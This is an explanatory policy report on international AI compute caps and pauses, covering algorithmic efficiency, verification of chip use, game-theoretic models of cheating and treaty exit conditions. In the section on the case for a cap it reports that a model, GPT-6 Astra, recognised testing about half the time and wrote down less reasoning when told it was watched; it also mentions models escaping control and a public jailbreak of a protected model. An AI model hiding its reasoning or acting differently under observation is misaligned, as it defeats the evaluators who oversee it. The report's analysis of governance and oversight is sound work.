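Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. An equally large advance on the first day of the treaty would shorten the 3.3 years in the table to about 1.5.

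The rule on chip clusters would also become less effective. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes secret training on an unmonitored cluster impractical. After a 36-fold gain in efficiency, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about three weeks.

Governments could respond by lowering the cap every year. If training efficiency triples each year, they would have to cut the cap from 10^24 to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP within four years to keep the most capable legal model at the same level. That is slightly above the largest training run that MIRI would leave unsupervised. Lower limits also cover more people and smaller machines. The forum post *is a pause enforceable new paper out* suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, where training runs are too small to police.

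This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well. If the restrictions cut the yearly efficiency gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, developers under a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need almost nine years, instead of 3.3, to match the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model. The compute cap alone might slow efficiency gains, because developers often need large training runs to test whether a new method works at scale. It could also speed them up if companies barred from bigger runs moved their money and engineers into efficiency. Past rates are therefore a poor guide to what would happen under a cap, particularly one without research limits.

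A cap can also include a safety margin. *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause*, another forum post, proposes setting the cap so low that a cheater would need a long time to get from the legal limit to a dangerous model. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's uranium enrichment so that other countries would have time to react if Iran tried to build a bomb.

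### The case for a cap

Only a cap is meant to stop a dangerous model from being built. A process rule lets the developer build it as long as they report on it. An evaluation requirement usually applies once there is a model to test. By then, someone could steal it, the company could use it internally, or it could escape, even if regulators refused to allow its release.

Control would also become much more intrusive once such a model existed. *The Closing Window* explains that a cap on training could leave inference on today's models alone, since they aren't catastrophically dangerous. If someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor inference too, including on any small cluster that could run it. An early cap would therefore intrude less on people's privacy than a late one, but governments would have to adopt it before they had seen the danger,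 when they are least likely to agree that it exists.

Caps are more attractive if tests are becoming less useful. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says GPT-6 Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time. When testers told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of that reasoning down. By her account, the testers said they could not judge Astra's safety, but OpenAI released it anyway. A model can't get around a compute cap by behaving well during a test, because the cap, unlike an if-then commitment, doesn't depend on someone detecting the dangerous capability.

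A shared cap would also address a problem that companies themselves describe. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". It also says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. If every frontier developer had to stop at the same point, none would lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

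The case for a cap assumes that larger models are likely to be dangerous and that safety researchers would make good use of the extra time. MIRI argues that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. A government that thinks the chance is one in a million, or that safety methods will improve only if researchers work on more powerful models, has much less reason to agree.

### Lost benefits and a faster race afterwards

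A cap would leave today's models available, and businesses could keep finding uses for them. Rodriguez thinks these uses alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, expected a pause in developing new models to cause no "material slowdown" in the growth of AI companies. But when several industry leaders called for a slowdown in September, shares in Nvidia fell 3 percent in a day and shares in Intel fell 6 percent.

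Brookhart's point is more convincing for a pause of months than for one of ten years. A longer cap prevents more of the discoveries that only better models could make. Some patients would die of diseases that a more capable model might have helped to cure, and nobody can count them in advance. MIRI accepts that its treaty would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

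In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. They would rather specify when the automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. This would preserve more of the benefits, but the company could still build the model.

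A pause could also be followed by dangerously fast progress if chips keep piling up while developers wait, as the AI Futures Project has warned. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines this in a model of a laboratory whose compute keeps growing during a pause. The laboratory faces one risk from holding a powerful AI model, which adds up over time, and another from each step to a more powerful one.

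In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the laboratory's risk exposure while it waits, because its current model is fairly safe. The pause then reduces later exposure by 0.201, because the laboratory catches up faster and spends less time at each dangerous level. Later pauses are less effective because the laboratory holds a more dangerous model while it waits. A pause that begins after month 12.8 increases total risk.

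The early pause helps only if the risk of advancing rises in proportion to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles that risk, the rush afterwards could make the pause harmful. Both the hardwired pause and MIRI's treaty, which allows limits on yearly chip production, could prevent the rush by stopping the growth of compute. But in the paper's model, if nobody learns anything during a pause without compute growth, the pause only adds risk. The benefit would then depend entirely on what safety researchers and governments did with the time.

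### Frozen advantage, vague limits and defection

A cap could protect the companies that are already ahead. If new frontier training stops, the owner of the best approved model won't face competition from a better one. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that such developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position. Gil Luria, a technology analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI favour regulation because they could shape it to keep out competitors. This possible self-interest is a good reason to be wary of letting companies write the limits, as OpenAI proposes, but it doesn't disprove the danger that a cap is meant to prevent.

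How a cap affects the balance between states depends on its design. MIRI admits that its treaty would give up the American technological lead, since nobody could train new frontier models. But American companies would keep their existing models, and a state without good models would have to rely on another country's. Such a state might demand access to those models as a condition of joining.

Other critics worry about governments' power over citizens. MIRI's treaty would put AI chips in monitored sites and have governments watch researchers, and an authoritarian state could abuse both measures. MIRI replies that superintelligence built by one company would concentrate far more power in fewer hands. That may be true, but it will reassure only people who think superintelligence is realistic.

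The vaguest proposals give governments little that is specific to accept or refuse. MIRI's treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the treaty treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence has no such rule. A company could therefore sincerely support it and keep training larger models, saying that none of them is superintelligent yet.

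States would be tempted to cheat even on a clear cap, and more efficient training would make cheating easier to hide. Eichengreen and colleagues reply that governments deal with each other repeatedly, so a state may gain less by cheating than it would lose if the agreement collapsed. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that low-tech methods would be enough to verify the limits. A cap would also not bind states outside the agreement. MIRI estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before China caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else did.

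### Lewis's political objection

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, doubts that the political conditions for any serious agreement exist. He wrote in August for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, about calls to restrict the use of AI in making biological weapons, but most of his argument also applies to a general cap. American and Soviet leaders negotiated over nuclear weapons because they remembered the Second World War and had been through the Cuban missile crisis. He sees no comparable shared fear of AI, and writes that China seems to believe it can manage the risks without pausing development.

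He also warns that China might join negotiations mainly to hold back the United States. In talks on conventional weapons, he says, China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Similarly, if only American companies were training models above 10^26 FLOP, a compute cap at that level would apply to both countries on paper but stop only the Americans. This objection is weaker against MIRI's much lower limit, because DeepSeek-V3 would have exceeded it.

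Lewis thinks each additional participant makes agreement harder, and he would keep the talks away from the United Nations. MIRI's two-member council fits that advice. But Lewis expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want a say, and MIRI's plan requires almost every country to obey rules that two of them would control.

His claim that China appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States is now partly out of date, because the two governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel a few weeks after he wrote it. MIRI concedes that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, and it proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding limits as political will grows. The new channel would fit that first stage, but nothing either government has said since August suggests that it now fears AI enough to stop building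 it.

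## Could rival states verify a cap?

Even two governments that wanted a cap would each need to know that the other was keeping to it. They could probably check a cap on very large training runs if they let each other's inspectors into their data centres. A cap as low as MIRI's would be harder to check, and a ban on research would be harder still.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, divides verification into four questions: whether chips did the work their owner declared, whether that work was legal, whether the owner also used those chips for something undeclared, and whether anyone has chips that inspectors don't know about. A cheater has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a violation with each of the first three checks but only a 30 percent chance of finding hidden chips,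 a well-informed cheater would use hidden chips and face about a 30 percent risk of being caught.

How soon states could use each method depends on how much new technology it needs. The table gives rough estimates by MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024), from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The estimates assume strong political support for an agreement and an opponent prepared to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

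| Method | What it would show | What the inspected state gives up | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | How many chips each owner claims to have, and where | Numbers and locations | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips | Missing or extra chips at a declared site | Entry to the building | Under 1 year |
| Monitored gates and fences | Chips entering or leaving | A continuing foreign presence | Under 2 years |
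| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Approximate locations | 2–4 years |
| Satellite images | New data centres, chip factories and power plants | Nothing that satellites can't already see | Under 1 year |
| Limits on network connections | That a group of chips can't join a large training run | Entry to the building and some flexibility | Under 1 year |
| Power and network "signatures" | Departures from approved work | Brief access to code | Under 2 years |
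| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the work took place as declared | Code, data and parameters, inside a secure facility | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof devices attached to chips | What the chips are computing | A monitoring device beside each chip or server | 2–5 years |

The verification methods that could be ready within a year mostly use existing tools, such as satellites and serial numbers, but no international system applies them to AI chips. According to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), checks on what chips are computing still need a good deal of development.

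### Declaring and counting chips

Each state would first declare which data centres contain AI chips, how many chips each one has and who owns them. Inspectors would then visit and compare serial numbers with the list. They wouldn't have to check every chip. If 1 percent of the chips listed at a site were missing, a random sample of 300 from the list would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time.

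A count can go out of date the next day, so inspectors would also install cameras and monitor the gates, much as American and Soviet inspectors monitored missile factories. The cameras could point at the racks of chips without showing any code. Moving the chips into fewer buildings would make monitoring easier, and companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than relying on finding suspicious buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from one of these factories to its data centre.

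Older chips are a bigger problem, because millions are already in use and nobody has kept a central record of them. Suppose a state had a million Nvidia H100s and left 1 percent of them out of its declaration. Running at half their peak speed, the 10,000 undeclared chips could perform 10^24 operations, MIRI's limit, in less than two and a half days, which would leave inspectors almost no time to find them. Under a cap of 10^26 operations, inspectors would have almost eight months.

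Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known location would send the chip a signal, and the delay before the reply would limit how far away the chip could be. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds would place the chip within about 300 kilometres of the server. This reveals less than a visit does, but it works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

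### Finding undeclared sites

Satellites can detect the construction of a large data centre and its power supply, but they can't easily show whether it contains AI chips. Intelligence agencies can look for other signs, such as purchases, recruitment and communications, without the other state's cooperation. But they may be unwilling to reveal how they obtained their evidence, which makes it less useful for persuading anyone else.

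People who work on a secret project may also reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 people credited by OpenAI for work on GPT-4 and 1,254 credited by Google for Gemini. Neither figure is likely to include everyone who built or maintained the data centres. A treaty could give workers a safe way to contact inspectors, and regular interviews would make it harder for employers to keep them away from inspectors. Scher suggests paying informants and offering asylum to them and their families. The US financial regulator already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

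Nobody knows how well this would work against a state that chose a small, loyal team and watched it closely. The team could also shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Using several methods together would improve the odds of finding a secret site. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 40 percent chance of exposing it, and their successes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78 percent. It would be lower if the same secrecy measures worked against all three.

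Inspectors who suspected a site would need permission to enter it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the other state can't refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. An AI treaty could treat a refusal as a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what was inside. But a refusal isn't proof of cheating, since Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s after suspending its weapons programmes.

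### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding all the chips wouldn't show whether anyone was using them to break the cap, because training a model and running a finished one use the same basic arithmetic. Inspectors could most simply tell the two apart by reading the code, which requires no new technology but exposes some of the most valuable secrets a company or government has. Scher and Thiergart observe that access can often substitute for technology, so verification tools that don't exist yet matter most to states that refuse access.

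Inspectors would only need to show that a data centre had too little unexplained computing time for an illegal run. At half its peak speed, an H100 needs about 560,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations in that month, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of those hours, but with a limit of 10^26, they would have to account for only about 22 percent. Unexplained hours add up over months, so a long agreement needs more precise checks than a short one.

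Even honest records can understate the computation used in a training run, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run declared at 10^25 FLOP actually took 1.5 × 10^25. The difference, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, is five times MIRI's limit.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, rerun the training for those intervals and see whether the results nearly matched. They could do this in a secure facility like those that might host joint model tests. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, and the inspected side would control what information left the building.

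Other methods reveal less about the code. Inspectors could watch a data centre do approved work, record its power use and network traffic, and investigate if the pattern later changed. They would need to see the code during the first recording and again after any major change. Alternatively, a treaty could limit how chips connect to one another. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, but a small group can run a finished text model with little communication with other chips. The treaty could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any code.

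Scher and Thiergart think network limits may be one of the best options if states need verification soon. But the limits could slow legitimate uses such as video, and they would become less effective if developers learned to train models over slower connections.

Monitoring built into the chips would reveal the most. Nvidia, Huawei and others have built or announced security features that could help, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a trial of confidential testing with Anthropic. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judges that the security features in current chips are unlikely to withstand attacks by a state. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices attached to existing chips would be cheaper, and both sides could take samples apart to look for hidden functions. Funding for research on these devices has been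 tiny by comparison, with one funder giving $4.1 million in 2024.

The RAND paper's methods are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. At half speed, 5,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, 19 times MIRI's cap, so the methods might miss many violations. The methods could still be good enough if dangerous models needed far more compute than the cap allowed. If danger began at 10^27 FLOP, for example, inspectors who reliably caught runs above 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a large margin. Better algorithms would gradually reduce that margin.

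### Why limits on research are harder to check

A useful experiment may need far fewer chips than a large training run. Scher cites a 2025 study of the algorithmic advances used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of them with fewer than eight H100s, or roughly 10^21 operations. Such experiments could fall below the thresholds at which MIRI's treaty would start to monitor chips and training. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

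Developers need larger experiments to test methods at scale, and these would be easier to detect. But nobody has established how much a chip shortage would slow research. Estimates vary widely, so a treaty that relied on a shortage to slow research could fail.

Forbidden research is hard to define, so inspectors would also have to judge whether a piece of code contained a new method and whether that method would improve frontier models. Scher does not say which research states should forbid and asks only how they could check compliance once they had decided.

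The paper lists 28 possible measures, some of which prevent violations rather than detect them. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most promising ways to find secret projects. At known companies, software could review code and the tasks given to AI models, and alert a human inspector only when it found something suspicious. Inspectors could also work full time at these companies, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. If a company's models kept improving despite limits on both compute and research, that would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of a violation.

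Perhaps the most useful measure would be to check every training run on declared chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few computers, but it couldn't use it in a large declared data centre without revealing it. Enforcing the research limit would again depend partly on counting chips, because these checks wouldn't stop the team from using the algorithm at a hidden site.

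AI could soon make research limits even harder to check. A secret project now needs both experts and chips. If AI models could do the research, it would need only chips, and fewer people could reveal it. Monitoring AI models raises fewer objections than monitoring people, but inspectors would first have to know where the models were running.

A ban could still reduce research without perfect inspection, because most companies and scientists obey the law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. The estimate probably applies better to companies and universities than to a secret government project, whose staff would have official protection.

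Checking research would also intrude much further into people's lives than counting chips. Some of Scher's measures would put monitoring software on researchers' work devices or require them to work in secure rooms without their phones. A democracy might accept foreign inspectors in its data centres but refuse to let them monitor its scientists.

### How quickly would inspectors have to find a violation?

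Detecting a violation is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how that time shrinks during a pause. Gan wrote the paper partly to test Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year verified pause.

In Gan's main example, two countries agree to pause for 36 months, and the follower is six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly continues, it needs 12 months to catch up. It can copy the leader's ideas quickly at first, but it has less left to copy as it gets closer, and its own research is slow.

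Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their total compute doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to close it. Its catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts development and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it fails, so it stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent.

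If monitoring produces an average of m findings per month, the chance of at least one within w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

The chance of detection reaches 32 percent when mw is about 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from a mutual pause and a race. The monitoring rate m can therefore be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings per month. At that rate, a 32 percent chance of detection takes 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If a cheater can catch up any faster, enough monitoring to deter it would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

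| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

In the model, cooperation can last until month 18.9, when catch-up time reaches the critical window. If the treaty also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, mutual restraint becomes safer and more valuable, and cooperation can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The model stops there because too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start.

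These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence of how governments value them. The more dependable result is that growing compute leaves less time to respond. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. A pause that also stopped training-chip production, like the hardwired pause, would remove much of this time pressure.

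The model also covers only whether a country gains by cheating. At the 32 percent detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. A government that expected a breakout to be catastrophic would probably want this extra protection but be unable to get it.

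Gan's model includes the money and effort that monitoring takes but omits the security risk of letting a rival look inside. If this exposure took a fixed 0.3 from each country, each would have 1.2 left for monitoring, the critical window would rise to about 8.6 months, and cooperation would end around month 12 instead of month 18.9. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. False alarms and disputed evidence would make an agreement harder to keep, although repeated dealings between the two countries might make it easier.

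### Why near-equal rivals need more monitoring

The follower in Gan's main example has much less compute than the leader and relies heavily on copying. A follower with equal compute can do its own research as fast as the leader. If it starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost, the two countries could never reach an agreement. At half the cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and they could at least begin one.

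If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation can continue until month 12.4 if a country needs a 12-month lead to gain a lasting advantage, but it can't begin if six months is enough.

Finke estimates that China is about seven months behind, which is close to the lag in Gan's example, so the difference in compute may matter a great deal. American chip controls could give the United States more time to respond to a Chinese breakout, though they also make a cap less attractive to China. Preventing leaks might help more. In Gan's model, catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9 if the follower copies the leader half as fast, but only to 13.3 if the follower's research capacity grows half as fast.

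### From a finding to a response

Inspectors can report a violation, but someone else usually has to act on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports suspected nuclear violations to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. They would also have vetoes on the council that MIRI proposes. Neither body could punish either country without that country's consent, so each government would in practice decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough and how to respond.

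Evidence of a violation will often be unclear. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests increasingly severe steps. The accuser could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks, require a temporary shutdown of the chips or impose partial penalties. It would also have to work out whether a company had acted alone. If the host government had a duty to report violations and did so promptly, that would suggest it wasn't involved.

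Detecting a violation, investigating it and deciding how to respond all take time. Suppose a follower began to cheat in month 12 of Gan's pause, when it needed 8.61 months to catch up. If inspectors noticed after four months, investigated for two and waited another two for a political decision, the leader would have less than three weeks left to restart. In the model, a one-month delay between a finding and a restart moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Governments have often taken much longer. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2014 but did not leave the treaty until 2019.

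The threat of a fast response also has to be believable. The penalty in Gan's model is a return to the race, the danger the pause was meant to prevent. In Gan's more alarming scenario, where racing from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. Greater fear of AI may therefore make a government's threat to race less believable.

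Rival states could threaten other penalties. The RAND paper mentions sanctions, export controls, the loss of shared AI benefits, and cyber or military attacks. Sanctions may work too slowly, particularly against a state that already has the chips it needs, and attacking a nuclear power could start a war. These penalties are most useful if threatening them is enough to deter a violation.

Some technical measures would act much faster. Chips could require a regular digital licence and stop working without it. But whoever issued the licences could shut down much of another country's economy, so a rival would be unlikely to accept this arrangement. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce this danger, but it could also let the violator block it.

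States might more readily accept an agreement, made in advance, to take any disputed group of chips offline within days, before anyone had proved a violation. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown from the site's power use. This would prevent training there while the two governments argued, but it would also interrupt any legitimate work on the same chips. A government running a hidden site would have no reason to cooperate, and its rival would still have to choose between sanctions, force and restarting its own programme.

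## What could lead states to accept stricter commitments?

Even if two governments could verify a strict agreement, either might think the danger too unlikely to justify what it would have to give up. Some proposals reduce what states give up by making the obligations depend on later events or giving them an end date. Others would reward states for joining or penalise them for staying out. Governments may also change their minds after an accident.

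### Promises that depend on a test

A state could promise to pause only if someone finds a dangerous model. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a version of this for companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model has one, the developer pauses some of its work and notifies the other developers, which pause related work too. They all resume once they have studied the capability and taken adequate precautions. The pause could be voluntary, or a law could require it. A legal requirement would reduce the risk that competition authorities treat the pause as collusion.

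*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which AI security institutes would set a compute threshold and test every model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If they found a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make its developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and to be effective it would need to include both the United States and China.

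A conditional promise, such as one to pause if a model fails a test, lets governments that disagree about the danger sign the same text. Suppose a pause would cost a country $100 billion. A government that sees a 10 percent chance of a model failing expects the promise to cost $10 billion. One that sees an 80 percent chance expects it to cost $80 billion, but also has more reason to want the pause. An immediate cap would cost either government the full $100 billion.

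The treaty pauses only the model that failed, so its country falls behind while rivals carry on. That gives the country's own institute a reason to let the model pass. Coordinated pausing removes this problem because everyone stops, but rivals learn from the notification what the model can do.

Governments would also need to agree on what counts as failing. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that can answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial to test whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would probably be slow, and the researchers would have to stop well short of a real weapon.

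The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose is unclear about what happens when a model's test results are inconclusive. They say that AI safety institutes should be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but also that a pause follows if the institutes determine that it isn't. An inconclusive test would stop the model only under the first rule. Britain's institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. If institutes applied the first rule strictly, few powerful models might pass, and the treaty would work much like a capability cap.

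Governments can make conditional promises most easily while no model is close to failing the test. A model that fails may be the most useful one their intelligence agencies have ever had, and governments will be tempted to reinterpret the test. A condition is easier to keep if it also serves the state's interests. Wiblin suggests that Congress could require American companies to protect their models from Chinese theft before they train more powerful ones. American officials already want that protection, and companies can provide it without permanently giving up the next model.

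### Starting weak and tightening later

A framework convention is a treaty in which states first agree on general aims and institutions, then add specific obligations in later protocols. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend one for AI, according to Scholefield and colleagues. They would list the possible protocols at the start, set a timetable for negotiating them, and specify how to verify compliance, so that the convention doesn't stay too broad.

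Nuclear governance also developed in stages. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and Belfield notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, followed about a decade later. Governments agreed on the agency's model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. The ozone convention led to binding limits in two years, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after half a century.

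These cases suggest that a weak agreement leads to a stricter one when it makes the next step easier to take or harder to avoid. It might train inspectors, produce measurements that every side accepts, or set a date by which governments must decide on limits. A weak agreement is more likely to become a substitute for a stricter one if governments can cite it as proof that they have acted, or if any member can block changes.

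The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 could lead to stricter rules or take their place. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it doesn't set detailed standards for the auditors or put a federal agency in charge. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which Congress could later make compulsory. Or Congress could decide that the accord makes a law unnecessary.

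American testing policy tightened much faster than any of these treaties. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models. *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, argues that this quickly became a licensing system in practice. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. But nobody, including officials, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval. A government can tighten its own rules without a written standard, but other states need one to match those rules.

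Because AI is advancing so fast, Finke would reverse the order states followed for ozone. The limit would apply from the start, and states would decide later when to relax it.

### How a limit would end

Finke examined the exit clauses of eight treaty regimes, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None contained criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Some had a fixed term, and most described how a single state could leave. An AI cap probably needs more than a fixed term or a withdrawal clause, because states would give up benefits that they hope to recover once development is safe.

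He rates the possible conditions for raising a compute cap on four qualities:

| Condition for raising the cap | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
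| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

Ending a cap on a fixed date is simple, but the danger may not have passed by then, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. The cap could instead end after a period without incidents. This is easy to observe, but good behaviour by capped models is weak evidence that more powerful ones would behave well, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

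Progress in safety is the condition for raising a cap that best reflects the danger, but states would struggle to define it. They might require a capable model that nobody can trick into producing harmful answers. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers with good incentives spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none got harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first result, it would have raised the cap too early.

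Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to agree to the conditions, which would protect each from terms it considers too strict or too lax. If they couldn't agree within five years, they could extend the cap by two years or end it.

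This design favours a government that wants to resume development, because extending the cap requires agreement and that government could reject every proposal until the cap expires. MIRI's treaty instead keeps its limits until development is safe, and lets either the United States or China veto a change. Finke's version would be easier for a hesitant government to sign, but less reassuring to one that greatly feared AI.

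Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. In his example, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre. The members would want to be free to respond before it caught up. He chose four months because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. The Washington treaty required two years.

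This reasoning assumes that the cap is close to the size of current frontier training runs. Under a cap as low as MIRI's, an outsider could reach the limit with a much smaller cluster, so four months might be too long. But a shorter period would give the other members less time to persuade a state to stay or to prepare for its return to the race. Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

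### Access to chips

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only if they met international safeguards. This condition is based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without approved safeguards. Chip-producing countries would first register their chips, starting with reports from as few as six companies. They would then trace the chips from owner to owner, add security features, and finally cut off chip supplies to countries that refused to take part.

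The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have considerable leverage because they control the hardest steps in making chips. Other countries can't rely on stockpiles for long, since each new generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes further than an import ban by allowing only members to own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that already had such chips would therefore have to join to keep using them.

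Belfield expects the pressure to fall on countries that import many chips but had no effective frontier regulation when he wrote in 2024, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They might object to a permanent divide between countries that may build frontier AI and countries that may not. The threat of losing access to chips is much weaker against China, because the United States already restricts its access.

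Wiblin thinks that stronger export controls would improve the American position in treaty talks with China. Fist and colleagues recommend extending the American lead partly for the same reason. But controls are useful in a negotiation only if the other side believes it can get them lifted. Belfield expects bipartisan support to keep them in place for the foreseeable future. If Chinese officials expect the same, they have little reason to offer a cap in exchange.

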